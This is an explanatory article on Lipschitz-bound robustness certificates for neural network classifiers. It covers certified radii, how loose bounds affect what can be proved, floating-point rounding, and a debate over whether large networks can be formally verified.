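Suppose that L is an upper bound on the Euclidean constant of all the logits together, and that an image changes by a Euclidean length of r. The list of logits then changes by a length of at most L·r. If the top logit falls by a and a rival's logit rises by b, then

a² + b² ≤ (L·r)²

The top class's lead over that rival shrinks by a + b. For a given a² + b², this sum is largest when a and b are equal, at L·r/√2 each, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·r. Every rival starts at least one margin behind, so the class can't change if

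margin > √2 · L · r

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that any change to an image shorter than margin/(√2·L) leaves its class unchanged. They compute this distance, called the certified radius, for each image.

The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. If we measure both the pixels and the logits with the ℓ1 norm, a + b is at most L·r, so the factor is 1. With the ℓ∞ norm, each logit can move by the full L·r, so the factor is 2. Brau and colleagues give the general factor for a p-norm as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

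A sharper test treats the top class's lead over each rival as a single output with its own Lipschitz constant. If the last layer has row w for the top class and row v for the rival, its weights affect the lead only through w − v, so the lead's constant is at most the bound for all the earlier layers times the Euclidean length of w − v. For the rows (3, 4) and (4, 3), the last layer's spectral norm is 7, so the simple test multiplies the earlier bound by √2 × 7, or about 9.9. The sharper test multiplies it by the length of (−1, 1), about 1.4, which is seven times smaller. The improvement is large because the two logits mostly rise and fall together, which hardly affects the lead. The sharper test is never worse, since the length of w − v is at most √2 times the spectral norm.

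The same trick works for a single pixel. We replace the last matrix with the row w − v and bound the output's ℓ1 Lipschitz constant, for example by multiplying the matrices of absolute weights.

### A bound ten times too large

In this example, a classifier's logits have a true Euclidean constant of 2, but the best proven bound is 20. For an image with a margin of 5, the table compares the slack with the change each constant allows when one grey pixel's value changes. The last two rows hold for every image and use the rule that a probability changes by at most half the largest logit change.

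| Claim | Slack | Change allowed by 2 | Change allowed by 20 | Does the bound prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level never alters the class | 5 | 0.011 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 40 levels never alter the class | 5 | 0.44 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Black to white never alters the class | 5 | 2.8 | 28 | No |
| One level moves no probability by more than 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.04 | Yes |
| One level moves no probability by more than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.04 | No |

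All five claims are true. The bound gives a certified radius of 0.177, or 45 grey levels, while the exact constant would give 1.77, which is more than the distance from black to white. A bound that is k times too large divides the certified radius by k, so it still proves anything the exact constant would prove by a margin of at least a factor of k.

Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound for a small MNIST classifier trained in the ordinary way. The bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, but the median certified radius was still 0.012, or three grey levels in one pixel. So for about half of the test images, flipping the last bit of one pixel can't change the class.

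DeepFool, the attack they used for comparison, needed a median change of 0.97 to alter the class, about 80 times the median certified radius. A perfect Lipschitz constant would not have fully closed this gap. With the steepest slope found near each image in place of the bound, the radii would have been about 1.8 times smaller than the changes DeepFool found, presumably because the margin doesn't shrink at the steepest rate all the way to the border.

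They then trained the network to pass the test. For a chosen radius c, the training program adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one, so the loss is low only if the correct logit exceeds the others by more than that amount. If c is too large, the network minimizes the loss by giving every image the same answer. With a suitable c, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Changing one greyscale pixel moves the image by at most 1, the distance from black to white, so for more than half of the test images no one-pixel change can alter the class.

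The gain was smaller for a 16-layer network that reads house numbers in colour photographs. This training gave a median radius of 0.029, or seven levels in one colour value, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. A modified network reached 0.08, or 20 levels, but classified only 86% of images correctly.

### From a radius to pixel levels

Certified accuracies usually refer to a Euclidean radius, such as 36/255. Hu and colleagues note that a radius of 1 is common for randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions.

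A radius of 36/255 covers any change of up to 36 levels in one grey pixel. If all three values of a colour pixel change by t levels, the length of the change is √3·t levels. This is 34.6 for t = 20 and 36.4 for t = 21, so the radius covers changes of up to 20 levels in each channel.

| Radius | One grey pixel | One colour pixel, all three channels | Values that can each move one level |
|---|---|---|---|
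| 36/255 | 36 levels | 20 levels each | 1,296 |
| 72/255 | 72 levels | 41 levels each | 5,184 |
| 108/255 | 108 levels | 62 levels each | 11,664 |
| 1 | 255 levels | 147 levels each | 65,025 |

Turning a colour pixel from black to white in all three channels requires a radius of √3, or about 1.73. The last column shows how much a Euclidean guarantee covers beyond one-pixel changes. For example, a radius of 72/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to move by one level at once. A network can easily fail to meet a Euclidean guarantee and still be safe from every one-pixel change.

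The radius applies to the image that enters the network. If an MNIST digit is enlarged to fit an EfficientNet, changing one original pixel by one level changes the enlarged image by a distance of 13.9 levels, so a radius of 36/255 covers a change of only two levels in that pixel.

### What a failed test means

With a sound bound, the test's only possible mistake is to fail a safe image, which can happen if the bound is too loose. If an allowed change to the image alters the class, the top class's lead over a rival disappears, so that lead has changed by at least the margin. A sound bound is at least as large as that change, so the test correctly fails the image.

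Failing the test can be weak evidence that a network is unstable, as with AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues list norms between 2.75 and 11 for its eight layers with weights, and the product of these norms is about 790,000. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.002 grey levels, smaller than any change an image file can store. Every stored image with that margin would fail, however stable the network was. AlexNet is fragile, but Szegedy and colleagues showed this by finding altered images that it misclassified, not by using the bound.

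A failed test therefore doesn't show whether a harmful change exists, but an attack can sometimes find one. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the Lipschitz bound certified 46.1% of the test images with rounding ignored, and attacks found harmful changes for at least 33.4%. For the remaining 20.5%, nobody knows whether a harmful change exists.

Passing the test shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Murray also certified a network that classifies simulated particle collisions. In real arithmetic, 82.9% of the test cases passed, although the network classified only 71.9% correctly. About a fifth of all cases were both certified and wrong.

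A loose bound is enough only if it is sound. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a correction that turns a norm estimated by power iteration into an upper bound with high probability. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance that the corrected value is not an upper bound is below 10⁻¹².

### Uses that tolerate a loose bound

A loose bound is enough for a check that accepts some answers and sends the rest to, say, a person or a slower program. False alarms take up time, but they don't let an unsafe answer through. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a loose bound for networks that label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Its test allows for changes in the output that no change in the image could cause, which makes it pessimistic but very fast. It handles an image of 1,024 by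 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, while randomised smoothing takes about 600 times as long.

The test computes a certified radius for each label. Changing several labels at once requires changing separate groups of logits, so the square of the change's length must be at least the sum of the squares of their radii. Suppose that three labels have radii of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and that the image may change by a length of 0.15, whose square is 0.0225. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.02, which is within the limit, but including the third raises the sum to 0.06, so at most two of the labels can change. For a whole image, the program sorts the labels from smallest radius to largest and counts how many it can include before the sum of squares exceeds the limit.

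Loose bounds can also screen images before a slower method is used. In Murray's tests, the Lipschitz check took about 2 milliseconds per MNIST image on a laptop and certified 95.5% of the 10,000 test images, with rounding included. A verifier that takes 92 milliseconds per image, as GPUPoly did on a graphics processor, would need about 15 minutes for the whole set. If it examined only the 450 images that fail the Lipschitz check, the two steps together would take about a minute. An attack can shorten the list further by removing images that are clearly unsafe.

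### Uses that need a tight bound

Ranking networks by their upper bounds is unreliable, as it was for the ResNet-110 networks trained with noise. To prove that one network is less sensitive than another, we need an upper bound for the first that is below a slope measured in the second.

Nor can a large upper bound prove that a network is fragile, which takes an actual change that alters the answer.

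A small tolerance leaves little room for a loose bound. To prove that changing a pixel by one grey level moves no probability by more than 0.001, the bound on each logit's Lipschitz constant must be about 0.5 or less. A bound of 1 guarantees only 0.002. Large pixel changes also leave little room, because they multiply the limit for one grey level by up to 255.

### The dispute after the prize offer

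The commenter who suggested using the weight matrices to bound the change thought this would be fairly easy. The commenter argued that known techniques could tighten the bound and that floating-point numbers wouldn't matter much, especially if one accepted a slightly looser bound.

Hatfield-Dodds called this a crux of the disagreement. He replied that underflow, overflow and NaNs often disrupt training and sometimes affect models in use. He defined a checkable proof as one that he or someone he trusted could check, probably with a computer for the difficult numerical parts. When a reader suggested a published bounding method, he answered that it seemed to break the rule against running the model and to ignore rounding. He also doubted that its bounds would stay tight for much larger networks.

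For the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, he expected any provable bounds to run from minus infinity to infinity. He offered to bet that nobody would solve the pixel problem by 2025, or prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040. Another commenter replied that researchers would probably design networks to make proofs easier, and that AI systems might eventually write some of the proofs.

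In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he liked formal verification as one approach among several, but that many papers claimed too much for it. He argued that even models with a few billion parameters were far too large for the tools, and that conclusions reached by treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would be "completely irrelevant". He added that a proof about safety in the world also requires an accurate model of the world. For example, he thought that a proposal for DNA synthesis machines to prove their products harmless to humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

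Omohundro, a co-author of that proposal, replied that formal methods were underrated. He argued that a powerful AI would probably find any weakness that a proof had not excluded, so a complex system without a proof was likely to be unsafe. But he agreed that bounding the behaviour of large transformers directly was unlikely to be practical. He suggested leaving the network unverified and putting a simple program, a "gatekeeper", between it and the world. The network would have to supply a proof that each proposed action met a specification, and the gatekeeper would only have to check the proof. For DNA synthesis, the gatekeeper would check whether a sequence was on an approved list.

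This answers a different question from the one in the prize offer. A gatekeeper limits what a network can do, but does not show how much the network's output depends on one pixel. The two seem to agree on whether anyone can usefully bound a large ordinary network from its weights.

### What later results say about the dispute

A Lipschitz bound is easy to compute, but a useful one is much harder to get. The earlier estimate for an EfficientNet was vacuous even with all its norms equal to 1.

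Hatfield-Dodds's prediction about large models has held up well for networks trained mainly for accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes language models trained with a limit on their Lipschitz bound. One with 145 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, predicted text with 21% accuracy when its bound was below 10. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is finite but too large to store in float32, and with it a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound.

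LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, and its predictions on many ImageNet pictures can still be certified, so the claim that networks with a few billion parameters cannot be certified was too broad. The commenter who expected researchers to design networks to make proofs easier was right in this case, though the design reduces accuracy.

Both sides were partly right about rounding. The false guarantees that Murray found for float32 networks at the usual distances all came from deliberately chosen weights, so conclusions based on real numbers are still relevant to ordinarily trained networks. But prize entrants could choose their weights, as Maxwell did in the underflow construction, so Hatfield-Dodds was right to insist on floating-point numbers for the prize.

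A looser bound helps, as the commenter suggested, if it includes a separate term for rounding error. Murray's version lost few guarantees on most float32 networks, and none when the networks themselves ran in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding may be a bigger problem for larger networks. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, but their guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Murray's method could not certify anything for networks running in a more precise 16-bit format. If LipNeXt also runs in bfloat16 after training, rounding could matter a great deal.

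Tobler and colleagues found bugs in an earlier certifier, which supports the demand for checkable proofs. Their own verified program shows that researchers can meet that demand, at least for dense ReLU networks. Murray's later work also supports the suggestion that AI systems could help. Murray developed the machine-checked theory with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, assumptions and statements of the main theorems. The proof assistant checked the steps of the proofs.
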